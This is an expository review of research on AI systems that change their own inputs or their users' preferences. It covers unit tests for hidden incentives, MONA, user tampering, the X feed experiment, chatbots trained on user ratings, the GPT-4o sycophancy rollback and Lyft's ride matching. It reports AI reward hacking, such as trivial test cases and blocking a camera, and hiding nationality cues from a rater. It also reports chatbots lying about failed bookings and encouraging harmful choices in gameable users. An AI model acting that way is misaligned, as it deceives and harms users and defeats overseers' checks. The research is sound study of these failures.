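Population-based training failed even with an interval of one step, which kept it from comparing results over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5, and the outer loop copies it over another agent. In the next round, the copy earns 0.5 but the original defector earns −0.5. If we continue the example, both defectors then earn −0.5 while the cooperators earn 0, so the outer loop starts replacing defectors with cooperators.

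Q-learning can fail the test without any outer loop, because it estimates the average immediate reward of each action from its own history. If cooperation and defection were equally common as the previous action, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But this agent explores at random only 10% of the time and otherwise takes the action it rates higher. Most defections therefore follow defections, and most cooperative actions follow cooperative ones, which moves the average for defecting towards −0.5 and the average for cooperating towards 0. In the failed runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07 and the agent cooperated most of the time. Krueger and colleagues had started the agent with an invented memory of a bad experience with defection and set its initial previous action to cooperation. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect.

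### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to the next copy of the environment after every step. With 100 learners there are 100 copies. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection.

In the dilemma, q now describes the behaviour of the agent previously in that copy. An agent that cooperates still loses 0.5, but the benefit of 1 goes to its successor, a rival in the next selection. The outer loop therefore favours defection too. In both tests, swapping reduced undesired behaviour to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. It also prevented the Q-learning failures.

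The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. This is likely because repeated copying fills a small population with near-identical agents, so an agent often benefits when its own copy cooperates.

### A simulated news site

To see whether selection could have similar effects in a more familiar setting, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user visits, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. The more that type of user likes the top article, the more often users of that type return. The simulation also slightly raises their interest in that type of article, because psychologists have found that repeated exposure makes a news story seem more accurate.

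In 20 trials, Krueger and colleagues trained recommenders only to predict clicks, comparing 20 trained separately with 20 under population-based training, which copied the most accurate ones every 10 steps. Under population-based training, accuracy improved faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually made up nearly the whole audience.

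The simulation's rules guarantee some change in the audience with any recommender, so the comparison between recommenders with and without selection matters more than the amount of change. Greater accuracy might also increase the change by itself. At equal accuracy, though, recommenders under selection caused more change than the others when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below 60%.

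Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change. All 20 copies of the site started with the same audience, but the audiences soon diverged, so a recommender that moved between copies at every step kept making wrong predictions about its users. Swapping mainly slowed learning when there was no selection. It works in the unit tests because every copy of the environment keeps following the same simple rules and has the same best immediate action.

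### From toy tests to real systems

The unit tests show that a system with a short-sighted objective can still exploit its influence, so a designer can't rely on that objective alone to prevent it. The tests don't measure how often this happens or estimate the risk on a real news site, and Krueger and colleagues call their own simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality". A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure, since the same method might fail with a larger population or a different start.

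Companies also run outer loops when they compare versions of a product. Suppose a news site gives each of three recommenders its own group of readers for a month, then keeps the one with the most clicks in the final week. A recommender that made its readers' interests narrower and easier to satisfy could win, even if it had learned only from immediate clicks. If the site instead picked a recommender at random for every visit, each would serve readers influenced by all three. This would remove most of the advantage of changing readers' interests, as context swapping does, but it would also hide the benefits of a recommender that readers came to value over time.

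A recommender may still change its readers by accident when its incentive to change them is hidden. Krueger and colleagues nevertheless prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding the recommender for keeping readers' preferences fixed, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments.

### Short-sighted training for language models

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses short-sightedness as a safety measure for more capable agents. It trains an agent on the reward for its current step plus an overseer's rating of how useful that step looks for the rest of the task. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer.

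In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic grader checked whether the test cases were correct, but not whether they were thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial test cases, which made the later coding step easier. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests it had not written. Training with MONA produced lower measured reward but better code.

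In a simpler simulation, an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in. The agent can earn two rewards by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to do this, while a MONA agent did not.

In MONA, the overseer's rating must not depend on what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a model that had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, even though nationality would have helped predict the correct decision. When they based the rating on the decisions a frozen model made from the summaries, the agent learned to hint at nationality through its tone. By the same reasoning, developers who trained many MONA agents and kept the one with the highest total reward would be adding an outer loop like the one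 that failed the unit tests. MONA also cannot prevent cheating within a single step, such as hard-coding the expected answers in a program.

### Feedback within a single task

A language-model agent can alter its own inputs without any further training. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes the usual design as

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

where C is the text the model reads, a is its action, o is the result, and ⊕ means appending them to the text. Each action thus becomes part of the next input. This kind of shift doesn't always help the agent. The paper's subject is small models that repeat a command immediately after it has failed.

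Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, study agents that use such feedback to pursue an objective more effectively, with harmful side effects. For example, an agent that writes posts and reads their click counts might make each post more sensational than the last. They report that neither better prompts nor larger models solve the problem. *COBALT* (2026) finds that even recent models still do this when they receive incorrect test cases in coding tasks, and that training on such cases only partly helps. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports similar behaviour, along with weakened safety training, in agents that update their own models, memory, tools or workflows.

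These agents can learn about their influence from the record of their past actions, so a short-sighted training objective may not prevent them from learning about the incentive. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post that shares an author with the 2020 paper, proposes a more direct check in which language models play the dilemma against their past selves. The post reports no results and notes that the test evaluates learning algorithms rather than finished models. It favours fine-tuning the model on the dilemma with γ = 0 over prompting, because a prompt would have to explain the goal and its wording might affect the result. Even then, a model might cooperate only because it was imitating the people in its training data, who often plan ahead.

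### Retraining as an outer loop

Developers also create an outer loop when they train a new language model on text that users made with earlier models and chose to publish. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove that this is a form of REINFORCE in which published outputs have a reward of 1 and discarded outputs have a reward of 0. This is because discarded outputs contribute nothing to the update, and training on published outputs changes the model in the same direction as rewarding them would. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) had already proved that repeated retraining on data chosen by a reward model maximises the expected reward.

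Corrêa and colleagues tested the process on planning puzzles with Qwen3 4B, a small language model. A program checked each plan, and they trained the next generation on the valid ones. The model solved 52 of 1,000 block-stacking puzzles at first and 154 after five generations. Without the check, it reached only 79, although its training data contained more than ten times as many examples. The loop thus optimised an implicit reward. But the program applied the same rule to every generation, so no model could gain by influencing the check.

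Human users may come to like what they see often. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect to a mathematical model of retraining. If developers train only on outputs that users have selected, whichever output has an early advantage eventually displaces the others. If they mix in enough data from a fixed outside source, the system settles into the same state wherever it starts. These results concern a single line of models, so the loop changes users' tastes without selecting for models that are good at changing them. To test for that selection, researchers would need to run several competing lines, each with its own users, and keep the lines whose users were most satisfied later on.

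## Recommenders and chatbots that change what their users want

An agent can also change its own reward function. When a delivery robot wore down its wheels, it earned less, but a faster delivery was still better than a slower one. A recommender that changes its users' tastes also changes the standard by which they judge its recommendations.

### A reward that depends on the person's state

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this problem with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. It is a list ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, where S and A are the usual sets of states and actions. Θ is the set of *cognitive states* that a person can be in. A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ.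 The transition function moves the outside world and the person together:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an *inaction policy*, which always does nothing, to separate the system's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. A policy influences the person if it alters the probabilities of their future cognitive states relative to inaction. Changes that occur under inaction are exogenous in the sense used here.

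An ordinary MDP has one reward function to score each step. In a DR-MDP, any version of the person can score any step, including steps that happen when the person has different preferences. For example, someone who wants to eat better may ask an assistant to refuse all later requests for fast food, then ask for fast food a month later and resent the refusal. The person's earlier self would score that refusal higher than their later self would.

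### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his original state. Bob's judgement of each action depends on which state he is in:

| Bob's state | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
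| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's judgements as he makes them. Carroll and colleagues call this *real-time reward* and argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning maximise something close to it, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Bob starts in his original state, so he rates the first conspiracy theory at −100 and each later one at 100.

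| Number of steps | Always show | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

At any horizon above two steps, the system does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objected when it started.

Designers might try to prevent this by learning Bob's reward function once, at the start, and using it to score every step. If they learn it while he is in his original state, the best policy is to do nothing. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to win him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Learning his preferences again every few months may not help, because if the system has kept him in the influenced state, he will give the same answers each time.

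Scoring every step by a person's initial preferences can also lead a system to push the person away from them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant can encourage him to become one, but he will hate it once he does. If the assistant scores every step by his initial ambition, it will make him a poet and keep him one, even though he will then rate each step at −10.

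### Why a larger state doesn't settle whose judgement counts

A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because, over ten steps, his original self would score constant conspiracy theories at −1,000 and inaction at 100, while his influenced self would score them at 1,000 and −1,000, respectively.

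Adding θ to the state makes Bob's conversion an ordinary change of state, as adding tread depth did for wheel wear. But the designers still have to give each step a reward, and Bob's rating of an action can change during the step. When the system shows him his first conspiracy theory, he moves from his original state, in which he rates the action at −100, to the influenced state, in which he rates it at 100.

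The obvious choice is the earlier version of the user, which gives the real-time objective again. Using the later version would give the agent a reason to influence the user even with a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues prove that designers can turn any objective into an ordinary MDP by adding the whole history to the state and giving the reward at the end. This works for every answer to the question of whose judgement counts, so it doesn't help designers choose one.

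Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes while tired and welcomes once she has more energy. Diana has the same rewards and transitions as Bob, so no rule based only on these can treat the two cases differently. Yet many people would think it acceptable to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob.

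Philosophers and economists dispute whether 100 points from one version of a person are worth the same as 100 points from another. A defender of real-time reward must assume they are to argue from these numbers that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. The defender could also argue that Bob would have rated the first step much lower than −100 if he truly dreaded the change, but his influenced self could raise its ratings in response, and the two could keep giving more extreme ratings forever.

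It is also somewhat unclear what should count as a changed reward. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from them at the time. Such methods detect hunger, tiredness and mistaken beliefs along with preferences, so the inferred function can change when someone has eaten breakfast and turns down a second one. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be odd to say this person's values had changed. Even if designers could separate beliefs from preferences, they would still need an objective that doesn't reward the system for deceiving people.

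### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose judgement should count. The table gives the best policy under each objective for Bob, starting in his original state with a horizon above two, and for Derek, who starts with his ambition to write.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Influence | Inaction |
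| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Inaction | Influence |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become under inaction | Inaction | Influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must leave their development as it would have been | Inaction | Inaction |
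| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring later steps | Inaction | Influence |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Inaction | Inaction |

Final reward gives the system the most freedom to influence people. A system trained on it would convert Bob even with a single step, because the converted Bob rates the action at 100. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, where people judge a reply after reading it. A reply can therefore raise its own rating by flattering the reader or hiding information.

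The two objectives that avoid influence in both cases do so by selecting inaction. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, accepts a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. It then excludes any policy that another acceptable one improves on. For Bob, each conspiracy theory lowers his original self's total by 110 compared with inaction, so inaction is the only acceptable policy. Unlike the constrained objective, ParetoUD would allow a tutor to change a student in ways that all the student's possible selves welcome, though such agreement may be rare.

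Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no correct objective when preferences change. They are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends and children who are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

### How far a shorter horizon helps

The calculation for Bob suggests keeping the planning horizon short as a precaution. If the system plans only one or two steps ahead, converting him isn't worth the initial loss of reward. With an infinite horizon, it becomes worthwhile when the discount factor γ is above 0.55. A short horizon also rules out some influence altogether, because a system that learns only from single replies cannot learn a plan that takes a month.

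Carroll and colleagues consider problems in which a person has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after leaving it. They prove that if the average reward per step is higher after the change than the system could achieve without it, maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon always leads the system to influence the person. The initial loss of reward makes no difference, however large, because it occurs only once.

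But a system with a short horizon can also miss the later harm of influencing users. Clickbait gets an immediate click but gradually destroys the user's trust, so a recommender trained only on the next click is rewarded for using it, while one with a longer horizon may avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. A short horizon also doesn't help people who have already changed. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, a system that maximizes immediate reward will show him another theory, for a reward of 100, rather than do nothing, for a reward of −100.

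It is also not always clear how short a system's horizon is. Krueger and colleagues showed in tests that selection among short-sighted learners can favour those that benefit from their effects on the future.

### Recommenders and simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested how different recommenders would change the same users' preferences. They simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. Items also have directions, and users engage more with items whose directions are closer to their own. After each choice, a user's preferences move towards those that are easier to satisfy with the items the user expects the recommender to offer. This rule comes from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences.

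Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, all starting near 130°. Users chose more predictably when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their preferences there. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning drew nearly everyone's preferences into one region of the circle. A short-sighted recommender had the same effect more weakly.

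The simulation estimated how preferences would have changed without the recommender by giving the same kind of users random recommendations. These users' preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. This comparison cleanly separates the recommender's effect from the users' own development. However, random recommendations are only a stand-in for having no recommender, because they still expose people to whatever content the platform has.

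Carroll and colleagues then scored each recommender's choices against three sets of preferences: users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
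| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary reinforcement learning system had the most engagement, but by their original standards, its users would have given its choices a slightly negative value. The penalised versions were trained to maximise the sum of all three scores, which partly explains why the last row has the highest sum. The penalty's effect on engagement is easier to judge. Engagement was about 30% lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning, which many companies would consider a large loss.

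A real company can't observe preferences or rerun its users' lives. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 records of what simulated users were shown and what they chose. Like OPEN in the worn-motor example, the method has to predict change under a policy that did not produce the data. A penalised recommender trained entirely on this model scored a total of 15.52 with the true simulated users, almost as high as the 16.05 for one trained on them directly. The model overestimated the unpenalised system's total, at 8.91 compared with a true figure of 6.33, but still ranked the two systems correctly.

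Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would increase the recommender's reward, and they say that this isn't true of every real setting. Their method also requires a known rule for how people choose among items given their preferences. The results show that a recommender will change preferences when doing so increases its reward and that a penalty can limit this, but not how much real people's preferences change.

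*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) introduces the term *user tampering* for cases where a recommender manipulates a person's opinions through its suggestions, as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement. In the paper's causal diagram, recommendations affect the user's hidden opinions, which affect later clicks. A system that maximises clicks over time can therefore increase them by changing the user's opinions, even if its designers left opinions out of its state.

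To explain why the diagram needs hidden opinions, Kasirzadeh and Evans describe two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both students, but the students will respond differently to an article about national politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that no practical redesign of the state would easily remove this hidden influence.

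They also simulated a recommender of political content that used Q-learning, the algorithm that learned high prices in the simulated markets. It consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, which made later recommendations matching their new views succeed more reliably. This matches Bob's case more closely than a general drift in tastes does, because the early recommendations lead to reward through the change they cause in users. However, the simulation was much smaller than any real platform, and the users could be polarised because the researchers had built in a known cause of opinion change.

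### A field experiment on X

Researchers can't observe the same real user both with and without a recommender, but they can assign people at random to different feeds. News events, elections and ageing then affect all the groups alike, so any later difference between the groups is due to the feeds or to chance.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned active users of X in the United States to either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations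 into Donald Trump unacceptable.

Switching the other way, from the algorithm to the chronological feed, had little effect on people's views or the accounts they followed, according to Nature Asia. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, says the asymmetry arose because the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Their chronological feeds therefore still included those activists' posts.

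This may explain why an earlier study with Meta, recounted by Bocconi University, found that turning off Facebook's algorithm during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on political attitudes. Suppose an algorithm changes the views of 5% of users during their first months, and the changes last. An experiment that later switches it off for half of the users will find no difference between the groups, because the algorithm has already changed 5% of both. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that the Meta experiments couldn't rule this out. But Facebook's algorithm may never have had such an effect, since the platform and its content were different.

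The experiment on X is strong evidence that a deployed recommender changed its users' opinions. The researchers found no effect on which party people identified with, so the experiment is not evidence that all of a person's politics can be changed as easily. The St.Gallen summary suggests that party identity may take longer than a few weeks to shift.

The comparison is also an imperfect measure of what users would have become without the algorithm. People with a chronological feed were still on X, reading posts that authors may have written with the algorithm in mind. The experiment measures how each person's own feed affected them, but misses any effect the algorithm had on everybody.

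The researchers also analysed the content of the feeds. Nature Asia reports that the algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets. Such an audit can identify a likely cause, but it cannot show on its own whether readers changed. Neither the audit nor the experiment shows user tampering, because the algorithm may have promoted posts that attracted attention and changed opinions only as a side effect. To find tampering, researchers would need evidence that the algorithm chose early posts because changing readers' opinions would bring clicks later.

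### Training chatbots on users' ratings

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers can use the clicks as a reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a language model learns from such rewards in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They let Llama 3 8B, a small model already trained to be safe, talk to simulated users, whose ratings came from other language models. They then trained the model on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process with the new version.

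The conversations fell into four groups. In the first, users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist and said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again. In the second, users asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed without their seeing it. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the fourth, they asked about politics in a way that revealed their opinions.

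Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging users to take drugs, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of harmful choices and agreeing with extreme political views. The conversations lasted only one or two replies, so a short horizon did not prevent this behavior. Training on conversations of up to ten steps did not make the harm noticeably worse, but Williams and colleagues attribute that to unstable training.

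In these experiments, every user rewards bad behaviour, which is unlikely for the therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users "gameable", meaning that the chatbot could get positive ratings from them by behaving harmfully. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them.

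A hypothetical example shows why the small share of gameable users gives so little protection. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and harmful encouragement raises the approval rate from 30% to 90% among them but lowers it from 80% to 20% among everyone else. A model that encourages everybody lowers average approval by 57.6 percentage points. A model that encourages only the gameable users raises the average from 79% to 80.2%, which would look like a modest improvement to a developer watching that number.

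Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found no difference between the trained models and the original. Williams and colleagues tried mixing safety examples into the training data, but even at 75% of the data, these did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they improved the test scores. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some cases. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

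In most of these conversations, the model adapts to its users without changing them. In the therapy and political conversations, the simulated person has fixed traits and rates a single reply, and the model learns which people already reward encouragement. In the booking conversations, the user also ends up with a false belief. Users' decisions change only in the conversations about trying something harmful, where the simulated users hesitate at first and the trained model makes them much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic, because the users always enjoy the harmful choice and rate the chatbot higher afterwards.

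Williams and colleagues did not include real users in their study, because repeatedly deploying such models would be expensive and possibly unethical. For evidence from people, they cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. Those raters came to hold false beliefs, but the study concerned the accuracy of answers, not what people wanted.

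### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies and had probably made the flattery worse. This fits what Williams and colleagues had found in simulation five months earlier. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test of the new reward by itself, so its account can't show how much the ratings contributed.

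Before release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive user data. Its release process had no test for flattery. In an earlier statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

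The episode shows that a widely used model adapted to its users' approval. OpenAI did not report whether the users changed. A trial that compares ratings can't show whether they did, because a higher rating could mean that the model had improved, that it was flattering people whose preferences stayed the same, or that those people had come to want more flattery. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before each release and to block releases over it even when user data look good. These checks examine the model's replies, so they could catch another flattering model, but they would miss one whose replies each looked acceptable while its users gradually came to depend on it.

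## Ride matching and other systems that keep learning after deployment

In 2021 Lyft, a ride-hailing company, introduced an algorithm that uses reinforcement learning to match drivers to riders and updates its estimates as it works. In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) call it the first documented ride-matching system to learn in real time. Lyft couldn't test the algorithm by giving two versions to different riders, as a company can with a chatbot, because all the riders in a city depend on the same drivers.

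### What Lyft's algorithm learns

Every few seconds, Lyft batches the waiting requests and available drivers, gives each possible pair a weight, and chooses the matches with the highest total weight. This can work better than sending each rider the nearest driver as requests arrive. Suppose rider 1 is 3 minutes from driver A and 2 minutes from driver B. Rider 2 asks a moment later and is 10 minutes from A and 5 minutes from B. If B has already gone to rider 1, the two pickups take 12 minutes in total, compared with 8 if A goes to rider 1 and B to rider 2.

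The new algorithm's weights include each trip's effect on the driver's prospects. It estimates a value V(s) for each place and time, which is what an average driver there can expect to earn over the following hours. For example, if one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the value is $225. The weight of a trip from s to s′ is

r + (1 − p)(γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

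where r is the expected fare, p is the probability of a cancellation, and d is the length of the trip. Leaving out discounting and cancellations, a $20 trip from a place worth $200 to one worth $170 has a weight of −10. A $15 trip to a place worth $210 has a weight of 25, so the algorithm prefers the lower fare.

The algorithm then updates its estimate for the driver's starting point:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

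With a learning rate α of 0.1, the $15 trip raises the value of its starting point from $200 to $202.50. A driver who waits without a match earns nothing, which slightly lowers the value of that place. Earlier systems learned their values from historical data and then kept them fixed, in one example for a week. Lyft's values can change as events happen. In Miami, they rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when demand increased and drivers were scarce, and returned to it several days later.

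### Does moving a driver change the environment?

Behdin and colleagues classify Lyft's main source of nonstationarity as action-induced, because every match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible later. But if the state includes every driver's position, this move is an ordinary change of state, and the rules that determine how drivers and riders move can stay the same.

Lyft's algorithm uses a much smaller state because the number of possible arrangements of all the drivers is enormous. It treats each driver as a separate agent, with one value function shared by all of them. The state consists of the driver's position, the time, and some information about nearby supply and demand. It leaves out most other drivers, so their movements show up as changes in the value of a place.

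Suppose an airport offers four $40 trips an hour, so four drivers there earn about $40 an hour each. If the matching policy starts keeping eight drivers at the airport, each earns about $20. When the state omits the number of drivers, the airport's value has halved because of the matching policy. Adding that number to the state allows a single fixed rule to describe both situations.

This also affects match quality. A fifth driver at the airport can expect to earn $32 an hour, but the drivers' combined earnings stay at $160 an hour because the fifth driver only takes trips from the other four. An algorithm that values places by average earnings will overrate the airport until drivers have waited there long enough to bring its value down. Lyft's algorithm therefore plans ahead for the driver it is moving, but mostly adjusts to the effects on other drivers after they occur. Information about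 nearby supply can reduce the error, and Azagirre and colleagues say that their weights only approximate what is best for the whole system.

Even a complete list of drivers' positions would not capture all of the algorithm's effects. If better matches raise earnings, drivers may work longer hours, and riders who wait less may use the app more often. These responses would count as ordinary state changes only if the state included people's habits and plans, which Lyft cannot observe.

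The pandemic gives some idea of how slowly drivers respond. Azagirre and colleagues report that when demand collapsed in early 2020, many drivers stayed on the platform for the first few weeks, and supply then gradually fell towards the new level of demand. The cause was exogenous, but a matching algorithm that changed drivers' earnings could cause a similar response.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

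If Lyft had used the new algorithm for half of its riders and the old one for the rest, the new algorithm would have spread drivers more evenly around the city, which would have helped both halves. The test would then have shown too small a difference between the algorithms, or perhaps none.

Lyft instead ran a *switchback experiment*, which alternates between two algorithms for everyone in a region. In the simplified version that Azagirre and colleagues describe, each week is divided into 168 one-hour blocks. A random draw decides which algorithm runs in the first block of each pair, and the other runs in the second. The following week reverses every assignment, so over the two weeks each algorithm runs once in every hour of the week, such as Monday at 8 am. Regular changes in demand therefore affect both algorithms equally.

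The difficulty is *carry-over*, which occurs when one block's results partly reflect the algorithm used in the block before. Suppose a city completes 100 rides an hour under the old algorithm and would complete 112 under the new one after drivers had spread out. Each hour, the number of rides moves halfway from its current level to the level that the active algorithm would eventually reach. If the company alternates strictly between the algorithms, it will measure the following averages:

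| Design | Old algorithm | New algorithm | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour blocks | 104.0 | 108.0 | 4.0 |
| Six-hour blocks, all data | 101.9 | 110.1 | 8.1 |
| Six-hour blocks, without the first three hours | 100.4 | 111.6 | 11.1 |

With one-hour blocks, the company would measure only a third of the true gain of 12. Longer blocks reduce the bias but give fewer comparisons, since a week has only 28 six-hour blocks.

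Lyft found that most of its measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch to the new algorithm. The algorithm can send a driver downtown only when a rider wants to go there, so redistributing drivers takes time. The company therefore needed time blocks of more than four hours, which it considered unusually long, and it discarded data from just before and just after each switch.

Lyft ran the experiment for weeks across its markets in 2021. The share of requests for which it could find no driver fell by 13%, so a region where 10% of requests had failed would have seen 8.7% fail instead. Riders cancelled 3% less often, and the share of rides rated five stars rose by 1%. Lyft estimated that the new algorithm would increase its revenue by over $30 million a year.

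The experiment is good evidence that the new algorithm improved matching within hours. The revenue figure is less certain because it comes from Lyft's internal models, and Azagirre and colleagues give no margin of error. It also extrapolates from a short test during the pandemic recovery to a whole year. If drivers later changed their hours in response to the algorithm, the true gain could be larger or smaller.

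The experiment also doesn't show how much Lyft gained from continuous learning, because the new algorithm both looked ahead and updated in real time, while the old one did neither. A third version that looked ahead with a value function held fixed for a week would have shown how much of the gain came from the real-time updates.

### Measuring slow effects with holdout groups

A switchback experiment cannot detect an effect that builds up over months. If drivers start working longer hours because the new algorithm is active half the time, they also work longer while the old one is active. In the example, this might raise both averages by 4 rides, and the measured gain would still be 12.

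To find slow effects, the company can keep the old algorithm in some cities as a *holdout group*. Suppose that over six months, rides per hour rise from 100 to 125 in cities with the new algorithm and from 100 to 105 in similar cities with the old one. The increase of 5 in the holdout cities is an estimate of exogenous growth, so the other 20 rides are the effect of the new algorithm. If switchback tests put the immediate gain at 12, the remaining 8 come from slower responses, such as drivers working longer hours.

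This calculation assumes that the effects are additive and that all the cities would otherwise have grown equally. With only two cities, a new stadium in one of them could account for the whole difference, so the company needs many cities and should assign the algorithms at random. Even then, the company can't use a holdout group to detect an effect that reaches all the cities. If a competitor cut its prices nationwide in response to the new algorithm, ridership would fall in the holdout cities too, and the company would mistake the fall for exogenous change.

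To find the cause, the company has to compare at least two policies and keep each in place long enough for people to respond. Holding one policy fixed in every city would not reveal the cause, just as it would not for the delivery robot's worn wheels.

### Separating exogenous variables from controllable ones

If the operator records many state variables, it can also try to find out which of them its actions affect. *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (Trimponias and Dietterich, 2023) presents algorithms for doing this from an agent's experience. In one example, a program that manages mobile phone towers is rewarded for keeping the number of customers with slow connections low. This number also depends on storms, traffic accidents and sports events. A storm may lower the reward even after a good decision, so the program needs many trials to learn that the decision was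 good.

They call a set of variables X causally exogenous if setting the action A to any value a would leave the future of X unchanged:

P(Xₜ₊₁, …, X_H | Xₜ, do(Aₜ = a)) = P(Xₜ₊₁, …, X_H | Xₜ)

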